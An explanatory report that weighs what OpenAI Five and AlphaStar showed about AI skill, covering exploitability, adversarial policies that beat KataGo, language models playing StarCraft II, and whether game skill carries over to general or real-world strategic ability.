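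AI researcher Vanessa Volz also pointed out in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* that the professionals had not seen some of AlphaStar's strategies before and had trouble reacting. AlphaStar may therefore have won more through surprise than through better strategy.

The effects of speed and strategy can therefore be only partly separated. DeepMind showed that an agent limited to half as many actions was about as strong, so its strength could have come from better decisions, more precise control, or both. To find out, DeepMind would have had to retrain the agent with aim as unreliable as a person's. The same approach would work for Dota 2 if the agent were retrained with a longer reaction delay and had to play from the screen, conditions close to those Musk has proposed for Grok.

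## Could players who practised against the systems find ways to beat them?

At least one team found a way to beat OpenAI Five, winning ten games in a row with the same strategy during a public test in April 2019. More than 99 per cent of teams never won a game. AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder did not know what they were playing, so they had no such chance to practise. The best measurements of this kind of weakness come from Go, where researchers trained programs that lose to amateurs but usually beat a program far stronger than any human.

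### Average win rate and exploitability

A program's average win rate depends on which opponents it happens to meet. Its *exploitability* depends only on the opponent best suited to beating it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define exploitability as the amount by which that opponent's average score exceeds the value of the game:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

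Here π is the program's policy and u(π′, π) is the average score of an opponent with policy π′, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The maximum covers every possible opponent. The value v is the score when both sides play perfectly, which is 0 in a game that favours neither side.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and 98 of every 100 opponents choose scissors while the other two choose paper. The program wins 98 per cent of its games, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible, because anyone who switches to paper will always win. Its win rate will fall once players discover this.

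Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games but not in one as large as Go. In large games, the win rate of any opponent that beats the program gives a minimum for its exploitability. By this measure OpenAI Five was highly exploitable, because Rerun, the second system that OpenAI trained, beat it in more than 98 per cent of games, but Rerun may simply have been a better player. To rule out this explanation in Go, Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats an ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. An attacker in such a cycle must be using a specific weakness in the program.

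### The tricks that beat the 2017 bot

OpenAI's one-on-one bot lost a game to a professional called Pajkatt in the same week it beat Dendi. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the match, which took place that Monday and which the bot won 2–1. In the game he won, Pajkatt bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had trained with only a few dozen approved sets of items, none of which included an early wand. OpenAI then added a set with an early wand to the list.

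Two days later, OpenAI noticed that the bot had learned a lure of its own. It lost a lot of health at the start of the game to tempt its opponents, which were other copies of the bot, into attacking too aggressively. More self-play taught the bot to counter this. Self-play was enough here because the bot could discover the trick itself, whereas a person had to add the wand.

The professionals' results also varied more than the bot's overall record shows. It beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 on the Wednesday. The next day Sumail, a one-on-one specialist, lost 6–0 to a newer version, which he called unbeatable, but he won 2–1 against the version Arteezy had faced.

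OpenAI then set the bot up at an event at The International, where people played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means. They found three methods that worked:

- **Creep pulling.** The player attacked the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared, so that they chased the player instead of marching down the path. After several rounds, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and eventually the bot's tower fell.
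- **An early speed advantage.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get a second.
- **Early spells.** Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill.

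The post gives no count of the bot's losses, so these tricks show that the bot had weaknesses but not how reliably people could exploit them. OpenAI thought it could fix each one in the same way as the wand, but that such fixes would not be enough for the full team game, which would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

### OpenAI Five Arena

People also tried to exploit OpenAI Five before its public test. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system lost only the third game of its August 2018 exhibition, after the audience had deliberately chosen its heroes to make the game difficult for it. In April 2019, OG chose an unorthodox team of heroes for its first game because it believed the system was weak against early ambushes and unpredictable play, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OG still lost, but it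 had only two games to try out its ideas.

From the evening of 18 April to the end of 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five through a website called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI said the event would help answer "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten".

In the competitive games, 3,193 teams took part, and 29 of them won at least once. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five, because people often left when they were losing, or even straight after choosing heroes. Leaving these games out changes the win rate only slightly:

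| | Games | OpenAI Five's wins | Its losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 7,257 | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
| Abandoned games | 3,140 | 3,140 | 0 | |
| Games played to the end | 4,117 | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |

The second win rate probably slightly understates OpenAI Five's strength, since it would have won most of the abandoned games anyway. Neither rate applies to the event's larger total of 42,729 games, because that total includes cooperative games, in which people played alongside the program.

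Teams in the Arena played only 2.3 competitive games each on average, so the win rate mostly reflects how OpenAI Five did against people with very little experience playing against it. However, players were also sharing ideas on Reddit and Discord.

The first human win came after 459 games and a little over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, though it was accused of cheating. GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games overall, which implies about 175 games, or six for each of the 29 teams. Practice probably helped them, but teams that played more also had more chances of a lucky win.

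Luck cannot explain the team's ten wins in a row. A team with a 24 per cent chance of winning each game would win ten straight about once in 1.6 million attempts. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that three other teams each won three games in a row, but that would require at least 44 wins in total, and there were only 42.

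ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team that won ten games avoided large fights and split-pushed, attacking along separate paths. The players also kept OpenAI Five's creeps from reaching the team's own base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five struggled to break in. The team used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and bought items that were effective against buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to protect its ancient, which the team destroyed quickly once it was exposed.

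The article gives no source for this account, but it fits what OpenAI knew about the program. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large fights, and this strategy led to few of them. Greg Brockman also said the program had yet to learn invisibility. The weakness probably arose because OpenAI Five had trained only against itself, so it had rarely faced a team that refused to fight.

The team could reuse its strategy because OpenAI Five did not change. An OpenAI team member who answered questions on Reddit as nadipity during the event explained that the Arena version was a frozen copy and learned nothing from its games there. Adding those games to the training would have made little difference, because self-play produced more data in about a minute than the Arena had since it opened.

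Some of the program's other weaknesses came from its interface. A commenter in the Reddit discussion pointed out that OpenAI Five could not see where a damaging spell called Shrapnel had landed, so its heroes walked into the area and left only after they were hurt. An OpenAI team member agreed that the interface left some things out. Training could not have solved this without the missing information. Brockman called the scripts that bought OpenAI Five's items a clear weakness, and training could not have changed those either.

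After the event, Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against ordinary game bots. The results support him, since the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, well above the 99th percentile. But an exploit can be hard to carry out and still work repeatedly for a strong team. OpenAI closed the Arena after about three days, so nobody found out how many other strong teams could have learned the strategy of the team that won ten games.

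### What AlphaStar's ladder test could not show

MaNa had already lost five games to AlphaStar when he beat it live in January 2019, so he knew something about how it played. But he beat the new camera version, which Korzekwa noticed had trouble with events on opposite sides of the map, and that trouble gave MaNa an opening. His win may therefore have had more to do with the camera than with his practice.

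The ladder test later that year was much larger, but AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. Players who lost had no way to know that they had faced AlphaStar, so they could not study its other games and come back with a plan. At tournaments, by contrast, human professionals know whom they will face and can prepare with recordings of their opponents' earlier games.

DeepMind had good reason to keep AlphaStar anonymous, because if players had gradually learned to beat it, its rating would have fallen during the test and no single number would have described its strength. Vinyals and colleagues wanted "approximately stationary conditions", but they acknowledge that these "do not directly measure" how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

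A short test can easily miss a rare weakness. Suppose that one player in a hundred happened to use a strategy that always beat AlphaStar's Protoss. The chance that none of its 30 opponents used it would be

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about three times out of four the weakness would not appear in the results. If it did appear, it would probably cost AlphaStar one game and look like an ordinary loss. On a ladder where everyone knew the strategy, AlphaStar would lose every game.

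### Adversarial policies in Go

Wang and colleagues measured exploitability much more thoroughly in Go, using KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. Like OpenAI Five, KataGo learned by self-play, but it also searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

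Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random play, and the training rewarded it for beating KataGo rather than for playing good Go. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Because the adversary would have lost every game at first, the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

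The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The method partly depended on those scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues blocked it by preventing KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result.

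Another adversary, later trained against the protected program, exploited a more serious weakness. This "cyclic" adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 1,007 out of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Amateurs could easily beat the adversaries, so the adversaries had not become strong Go players. Human experts could learn the cyclic strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without computer help. The same adversary beat other Go programs that it had never trained against, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

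KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and reports that an existing adversary needed only more training to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks, but the researchers trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 version. That adversary still captured a ring of stones, but a larger and longer one.

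| KataGo version | Visits before each move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, passing trick blocked | none | 100% |
| 2022, passing trick blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained against attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained against further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The defences helped. At 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 95.7 to 65 per cent, though each version faced a different adversary. But an opponent that isn't good at Go and wins more than half its games against a superhuman program has found a serious weakness. These tests end in May 2024, so they do not show how exploitable later versions are.

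### Do the Go results apply to Dota 2 and StarCraft II?

There is much less evidence for the real-time games. In the Arena, OpenAI Five played a large number of mostly inexperienced teams, and one team's ten wins showed that it had a weakness people could exploit repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues report no similar test of the ladder version of AlphaStar. The idea that somebody could have trained a program to beat either system almost every time, without playing well in general, is an inference from Go.

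One reason to think practised players could beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar is that both systems chose actions directly from their networks, without searching ahead. Search partly protected KataGo in Go. The cyclic adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, but only 72 per cent when it searched with ten million visits. Hidden information also gave opponents more ways to surprise the systems, as the players who won ten games against OpenAI Five did with invisibility.

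People would probably find it harder to copy a strategy that exploits a program's weakness in a real-time game than in Go. A Go player has time to think and can place a stone exactly where the strategy requires, but a StarCraft player may know AlphaStar's weakness and still be too slow to use it, a problem another program would not have.

AlphaStar also trained against the league's exploiters, a defence that KataGo lacked when Wang and colleagues first attacked it. The exploiters became less successful as training went on, but each main exploiter had less than a day before its reset, about 2 per cent of the time that a main agent trained. The Go adversaries used up to 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo. A longer attack on AlphaStar might have found a weakness that the exploiters missed, though the exploiters had a head start because they began by imitating humans.

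Human professionals also have weaknesses, and prepare for particular opponents, but they can change their approach after losing. OpenAI Five played the same way in its tenth loss to one team as in its first. The weakness in Go is also larger than a human champion's. It is hard to imagine a player who loses to most amateurs beating a human Go champion in 19 games out of 20, however carefully they prepared.

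The comparison is fairer if a program's developers can keep training it, since people keep learning too. OpenAI dealt with Pajkatt's early wand within days. KataGo's developer had a harder time, and new versions of the cyclic attack were still winning about eighteen months after Wang and colleagues first published their results.

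## Does skill at these games go with general ability?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could each play only one game, and OpenAI Five needed at least ten thousand times as much practice as a professional to play Dota 2 well. The strongest general-purpose large language models, which nobody trained for one particular game, can write a program that beats StarCraft II's hardest built-in AI, and they also do well at other games. But their opponents have been scripts or other models, so these results don't show how the models would do against professionals.

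### How much practice did OpenAI Five need?

Figures from Berner and colleagues allow a rough estimate. OpenAI Five learned from about one batch of data every two seconds, and a typical batch held about 2 million time steps. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. At 7.5 steps for each second of play, that gives

2,000,000 / 7.5 ≈ 267,000 seconds, or 74 hours of play in each batch

74 hours every 2 seconds ≈ 365 years of play a day

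365 × 180 ≈ 66,000 years of play in total.

The batches ranged from 1 to 3 million steps, so the total could be from about 33,000 to 99,000 years. Someone who has played Dota 2 for eight hours a day for ten years has about 3.3 years of practice. The gap was smaller for AlphaStar. Each agent in its December 2018 league played up to 200 years of StarCraft II, about 60 times that amount of practice.

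The comparison slightly favors humans. A new human player already knows how to read a map and can ask a friend what an item does, whereas OpenAI Five began with random actions. But these advantages can't account for most of a ten-thousandfold difference, which is due more to how little OpenAI Five learned from each game. Berner and colleagues found that producing almost twice as much data as the system could use made learning slightly faster, probably because the program was less likely to train on the same moment twice.

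### Did the skill carry over to new heroes or maps?

A good Dota 2 player who picks up an unfamiliar hero still knows how to earn gold and when to retreat. OpenAI partly tested whether its program's skill was general in this way. It briefly trained programs with hero pools of different sizes, including 5, 17 and 80, choosing each team at random from the pool. It then compared the programs in games that used only the five heroes in the smallest pool.

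The program with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of the one with 17. Berner and colleagues suggest that a full-strength player with the larger pool would need about 20 per cent more training time. (Taken literally, a speed of 0.8 means 25 per cent more, since 1/0.8 is 1.25.)

The second program learned to play the test heroes almost as fast as the first, although it had less than a quarter as much practice with each. With 17 heroes in the pool, any one test hero appears on a given team in 5/17, or 29 per cent, of training games. With 80 heroes, the figure is 5/80, or 6 per cent. Much of what the second program learned from playing other heroes must therefore have helped it learn the test heroes.

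However, the experiment covered only early training, when a program is learning basic skills that every hero needs. The differences between heroes may matter more at professional level, and Berner and colleagues accept that the slowdown could get worse. All five test heroes were also in every training pool, so the experiment shows that a program can learn many heroes at once, but not that OpenAI Five could have played a hero it had never seen.

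There is even less evidence for AlphaStar, which had trained on all four maps used in its ladder test. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) calls AlphaStar's "out-of-distribution generalization", its ability to handle situations unlike those in its training, "unverified". AlphaStar might have coped well with a new map, but DeepMind published no ladder results that would show it.

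### The method carried over, but the trained network did not

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on a software platform called Rapid, and used the same platform to train a robot hand to turn objects with its fingers. Berner and colleagues point out that both projects also varied the simulation during training. In Dota 2, OpenAI gave heroes slightly different starting health, speed and gold in each training game so that the network would learn to handle variety. It varied the robot hand's simulation so that the skill would carry over to a real hand.

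The robot hand's network nevertheless learned from scratch in its own simulation, using nothing that OpenAI Five had learned about Dota 2. OpenAI used surgery to preserve its Dota 2 network when the game changed, but this only moved the network to another version of the same game, where training then continued.

The robot hand is good evidence that OpenAI had a general method for training networks, since the method worked on problems as different as a team game and a mechanical hand, but it is no evidence that the network that beat OG had any general ability. The method's generality also depended partly on the engineers who applied it, who still had to build a simulation, decide what the network would observe, and choose a reward for each new problem.

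### Chollet's argument about unlimited practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against judging intelligence by skill at tasks. His reasoning was that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like if they can supply unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. A high score then reflects how much knowledge or practice they supplied, and is weak evidence of the system's ability to deal with anything new.

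Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

"Difficulty of generalising" is high when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has practised. Two players who reach the same level at the same game can therefore get very different scores. Experience, at the bottom of the fraction, is small for a person who becomes a professional after three years of play and enormous for OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five also has a low value for difficulty of generalising, at the top, because it played OG with the same 17 heroes and under much the same rules as in training.

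The best reply is that a system can be useful or dangerous however inefficiently it learned. If a laboratory can simulate a task cheaply, it can give a program tens of thousands of years of practice, and the program will be just as good as one that learned in a week. On this view, Chollet is right about intelligence, but intelligence in his sense is not what matters. The reply works well for tasks such as Dota 2 that a computer can simulate accurately, but not for tasks where practice is slow or costly, or where each case is different, because a system that learns efficiently would have a great advantage there.

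Another reply is that enough practice at enough different things might produce general ability. Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so by Chollet's measure their training is also very inefficient. They might still learn new tasks quickly once trained. Researchers can test this by giving them games that are new to them.

One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores from September for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its memory:

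| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with memory-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The foundation compares models by their Standard score. When it released the test in March 2026, the best model scored only about 0.5 per cent, so progress was very fast.

These scores are much better evidence of general ability than a win at Dota 2, because the model had to work out each game's rules for itself. They don't completely settle Chollet's question. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses shows how much a model's apparent ability to learn can depend on the software around it. The games are also far simpler than StarCraft II, and have no professional players to compare the model with.

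### How a language model plays StarCraft II

A language model needs the state of the game as text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, give an example from a Protoss game at 4 minutes and 18 seconds. The description begins with the player's 175 minerals and 154 units of gas. It then lists the player's army, with a number, position, health and current activity for each unit. Stalker 434, for example, is at position (44, 36), undamaged, and attacking enemy building 249, a Nexus. The model replies with a command in a fixed format:

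`{"action": "ATTACK_ATTACK", "units": [434], "target_unit": 249}`

The software checks the command and carries it out in the game. The model then receives a new description, and the cycle repeats.

Shen and colleagues made two changes to help models understand the text, and performance fell significantly without them. They combined the 17 workers in the example into one entry, because separate descriptions would make the important information hard to find. They also listed each unit after its nearest neighbour, because models have trouble working out from coordinates which things are close together.

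A text description of the game therefore spares the model some of the player's work, such as finding a Stalker in a crowded battle or remembering what a building costs. Some tests simplify the game further. In *Orak*, a set of 12 video games for testing language models, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) let the model choose from 72 StarCraft II actions, such as producing a type of unit. They acknowledge that their text leaves out information irrelevant to play, which favours the models.

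### What happens when the game does not wait

Language models can also be very slow. Park and colleagues normally pause StarCraft II while the model thinks, which removes the time pressure that makes the game hard for people. To find out how much this matters, they tested three models with and without the pause, against two levels of the built-in AI:

| Model | Average time to respond | Hard, paused | Hard, real time | Easy, paused | Easy, real time |
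|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 s | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are win rates. In real time, all three models lost every game at the hard level. A battle can be over in 27 seconds, so even a good decision may come too late. But speed was not the only problem, because GPT-4o-mini responded faster than GPT-4o and still lost to the easy AI. Each rate comes from only a few games, but a fall from 100 per cent to zero is too large to be mainly luck.

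These models date from 2024 and 2025. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the delay without pausing the game, by dividing the work between two newer models. One, JEV, chooses the next action, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. The other, GPT-6 Astra, reviews the game about once a minute and sets longer-term goals, such as how many workers to build and when to attack.

On its own, JEV failed to beat the built-in AI at level 2 of 10 within the 20-minute limit. It never built a second base because it kept spending its minerals on cheaper things before it had saved enough. When Astra's plan called for a second base, the software could hide less important purchases from JEV until it had enough minerals. With Astra planning, the system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the highest level at which the built-in AI does not cheat. It lost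 its only game at level 8, where the built-in AI sees through the fog of war.

Four games are a very small sample, since a system with an even chance of winning each game would win all four about once in sixteen attempts. Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the software when they added the planner, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from planning. Still, going from failure at level 2 to wins at level 7 is a large improvement.

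JEV also chose commands slowly in these games. Over 53 minutes of play in the four wins, it made 2,871 choices, but 1,955 of them were to wait. The other 916 amount to about 17 a minute, so JEV did not win by choosing commands at superhuman speed. This rate is not comparable with a human's actions per minute, because game code placed the buildings and handled the details of each order.

The same pair of models was poor at controlling individual units. It won only 7 of 105 short battles without any economy, even though the game paused while it made decisions. Without Astra's planning, JEV had won 3. Older StarCraft bots, by contrast, were fast but did not plan well.

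### How much of the result comes from the software around the model?

As in ARC-AGI-3, a model's results in strategy games depend heavily on its harness. Shen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with a harness that divided each decision into stages. A planner wrote an instruction in plain English, such as to build a barracks, and an executor turned it into a command. Checkers looked for mistakes in both and sent them back for correction, using rules from human experts to judge the plans. The researchers then removed parts of this harness and played against the level 7 built-in AI again:

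| Harness | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and checkers | 55% |
| Checkers only | 40% |
| Planner only | 37% |
| Neither | 2% |

The model was the same in every row, so most of its success depended on a structure that people had designed for this game. Shen and colleagues later trained the model further on data from winning games, which raised its win rate to 73 per cent. But that training made it partly a StarCraft II specialist, so its win rate was no longer a clean test of general ability.

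*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Beyond All Reason, a free real-time strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. In one-against-one games at the easiest of three levels, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash won between 17 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on which of four harnesses it used.

Their study also included human players, who had to use the same interface as the models. The game paused during decisions, and both sides gave orders to groups instead of controlling every unit by hand. This table compares the humans with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the eight models tested, using the best harness. Each cell gives the win rates at the three levels of built-in AI, from easiest to hardest:

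| Match | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100%, 43%, 30% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Two against two | 83%, 40%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Three against four | 17%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 80% |
| Four players, each for themselves | 20%, 7%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 70% |

The game waited for both humans and models to act, so faster reactions cannot explain the humans' lead. The models were worse at planning, and especially at working with allies or dealing with several enemies. The human results come from only ten games for each combination of match and level, versus 30 for the models, but the largest gaps are far too wide for the small sample to matter. Kim and colleagues did not include GPT-6 Astra, so their results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

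### Models that write a program to play for them

A language model can get around its slow responses by writing a program in advance to play the game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave models a description of a game, access to it, and an empty file. The models could run as many experiments as they liked and chose when to stop. The finished program then played without the model. For StarCraft II, each program played 16 test games on maps that were not available to the model during development.

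At Elite, the strongest level that doesn't cheat, three programs written by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games out of 16. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won 59 per cent of their games on average, and those by its older Claude Opus 4.8 won none. Against Cheater: Insane, the hardest built-in AI, Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 games. Fable 5's programs for this level lost every game.

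The models did more than repeat memorised code. In one session, a program won a game after 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed. Although the program had won, the model ran the game again with extra measurements and found that the army was wandering about because it had no record of where the remaining enemy buildings were. The model added a systematic search of the map, which cut the time by 67 per cent, and the final program won 14 of its 16 test games.

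Astra also learned much faster than AlphaStar. Its programs for the Elite level averaged more than 14 wins within an hour, whereas AlphaStar trained for 44 days. But AlphaStar reached a far higher standard, and Astra probably started with a lot of knowledge about StarCraft II from its training text. In Chollet's terms, this is prior knowledge and should reduce the credit Astra gets for learning quickly.

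Huang and Xiao's other games help to separate learning from memory. One was a dungeon game they had written privately and never published, so the models could not have read about it. The table gives average results for the two models:

| Game | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished dungeon game | 85% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, Elite | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, Cheater: Insane | 0% | 69% |
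| Civilization, one against one, normal difficulty | 5% | 100% |

Astra did better in every row, and Opus 4.8 won no games at Elite and scored only 39 per cent in the dungeon game. This is the clearest evidence that skill at StarCraft II can go with a broader ability. But all these tasks involve writing and testing a program, so the shared ability may be skill at programming and experiment more than at strategy. Each company's models also used that company's own coding software, which may explain part of the difference between Fable 5 and Astra.

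The results also varied widely between attempts, with 5 and 16 wins at the hardest level. In Civilization, a game of building an empire over many turns, another OpenAI model worked for about 190 hours on a single program and played some 300 versions of it. The final version lost all 16 of its test games, while two other programs by the same model won 12 and 16.

The programs Astra wrote could be as narrow as OpenAI Five. None of those it wrote for the Elite level won more than one of six games against Cheater: Insane. The best program it wrote for Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, but it could not play anything except StarCraft II. Astra itself had the general ability, much as OpenAI's engineers, rather than OpenAI Five, could move from working on Dota 2 to working on a robot hand.

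### Are models that win at StarCraft II better at other things?

Park and colleagues tested 15 language models on all 12 of their games. Eight of the models, all open models with up to about 72 billion parameters, won no StarCraft II matches against the built-in AI. These eight also did worse than the other seven on most of the remaining games. Some general competence therefore seems necessary to win at StarCraft II, at least for a model without special training.

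Among the stronger models, results at StarCraft II said little about results elsewhere. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the same average rank across the 12 games:

| Model | Average rank | StarCraft II | Baba Is You (a puzzle game) | Pokémon Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 100% | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 100% | 20% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 25% | 100% | 89% |

The StarCraft II column shows the win rate, and the last two columns show how much of a set task the model completed. GPT-4o looks far more capable than GPT-5 on StarCraft II but far less capable on the other two games. Chance may account for some of this because there were so few StarCraft II games.

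The models' ranking also depended on the opponent. Minitron-8B, a small model that never beat StarCraft II's built-in AI, was among the better players when the models played one another. Each pair played only once, so this may again be luck, but it is a reason not to treat results against the built-in AI as a measure of strength in general.

Even within a strategy game, a model that is better at one skill may be worse at another. Kim and colleagues designed short exercises that each emphasised one skill. At the middle level, xAI's Grok 4.6 met economic targets before a deadline in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In preparing for attacks announced in advance, Grok succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts and Gemini in 43 per cent.

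A more direct test is to train a model on games and see whether it improves at other things. Park and colleagues did this with two small models, using records of larger models playing. After training on ten games, the 3-billion-parameter model improved at 2048, a number puzzle it had not trained on, but only from 0.1 to 3.1 per cent of the maximum score. After training on all 12 games, it also completed some tasks in a simulated online shop:

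| Model | Easy shopping tasks, before and after | Hard shopping tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2.7%, then 0.5% | 1.9%, then 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0%, then 8.4% | 0%, then 12.6% |

The larger model got better, while the smaller one got worse. Neither won a game of StarCraft II on new maps before or after training. Park and colleagues attribute most of the improvement within the training games to the models learning to give valid commands, which is useful in a shop as well as in a game but is very different from strategic ability. The records also came from more capable language models, so the small models may have learned as much from how those models reasoned as from the games.

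### The opponents were scripts

The models that beat StarCraft II's built-in AI faced an opponent with fixed rules, so a program could repeatedly exploit any weakness it found. The highest levels cheat, which makes them harder to beat without making their play more inventive. A program called TStarBots had beaten a cheating level by 2018, a year before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster.

AlphaStar's results show that the built-in AI is far weaker than a professional. The networks that had only imitated human players beat the built-in Elite AI in about nine games out of ten, roughly as often as Astra's programs did. But on the ladder, AlphaStar's imitation networks were rated so far below the professional TLO that he should beat them more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

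Astra's programs are not necessarily at the same level as those networks, since two players who do equally well against a script can do very differently against people. Huang and Xiao also had the models write for the game's low-level programming interface, which would complicate a match with humans. DeepMind had considered that interface unfair for such comparisons.

None of these studies includes a game against a professional. Park and colleagues tested three human novices at StarCraft II, who won a third of their games against the built-in AI, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all of theirs with the game paused. Outperforming novices is a real achievement for models not trained to play StarCraft II, but it puts them roughly level with the specialised bots from before 2019, which could beat scripts but still lost to good amateurs.

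## Does winning at these games show strategic skill in the real world?

Winning at Dota 2 or StarCraft II shows that a program can plan against an opponent it only partly sees. It is weak evidence that the program, or another trained in the same way, could plan a war, run a company or negotiate a treaty. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned from huge numbers of practice games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Few real conflicts have similar conditions, though some smaller tasks within them come much closer.

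### What the laboratories claimed

At the end of their 2019 paper, Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's success suggests that general-purpose learning algorithms "may have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems". They argue that many practical problems, like StarCraft II, have hidden information, strategies that beat one another in cycles, and good solutions that are hard to find by trial and error. DeepMind was more cautious in its October 2019 post, where it expected the methods to work in "many other domains" but only hoped that they might advance its research on real-world domains.

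OpenAI's claim was more specific than DeepMind's. Berner and colleagues limited their hypothesis to two-team contests that are zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) and that computers can simulate in huge numbers. Both claims are about training methods, not finished programs, but OpenAI's is more useful because it gives conditions we can check. DeepMind's list of resemblances mostly describes what makes StarCraft II difficult, and a real problem can share all those difficulties without the features that let AlphaStar learn.

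### Testing the conditions

Several further conditions follow from OpenAI's hypothesis. A simulator has to contain the rules and a list of possible actions, and the program needs a score to improve. Practising in a simulator also makes failure cheap. Finally, two sides in a zero-sum contest have nothing to bargain over. The table compares the games with three kinds of real competition:

| Condition | Dota 2 and StarCraft II | War | Business competition | Diplomacy |
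|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, accurate simulator | the game itself | better for machines than for people | poor for customers and rivals | poor |
| Fixed rules | yes, between updates | no | partly, but laws and technology change | few |
| Agreed measure of winning | yes | for some tasks, rarely for a whole war | profit, but over what period? | rarely |
| Fixed set of actions | yes | no | no | no |
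| Cheap failure | yes | no | sometimes, such as a trial price in one shop | rarely |
| No bargaining | yes | no | no | no |

The simulator is the most important condition because training depends on it. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, which lack accurate models. For example, a computer can predict where a shell will land much more reliably than whether the people nearby will surrender.

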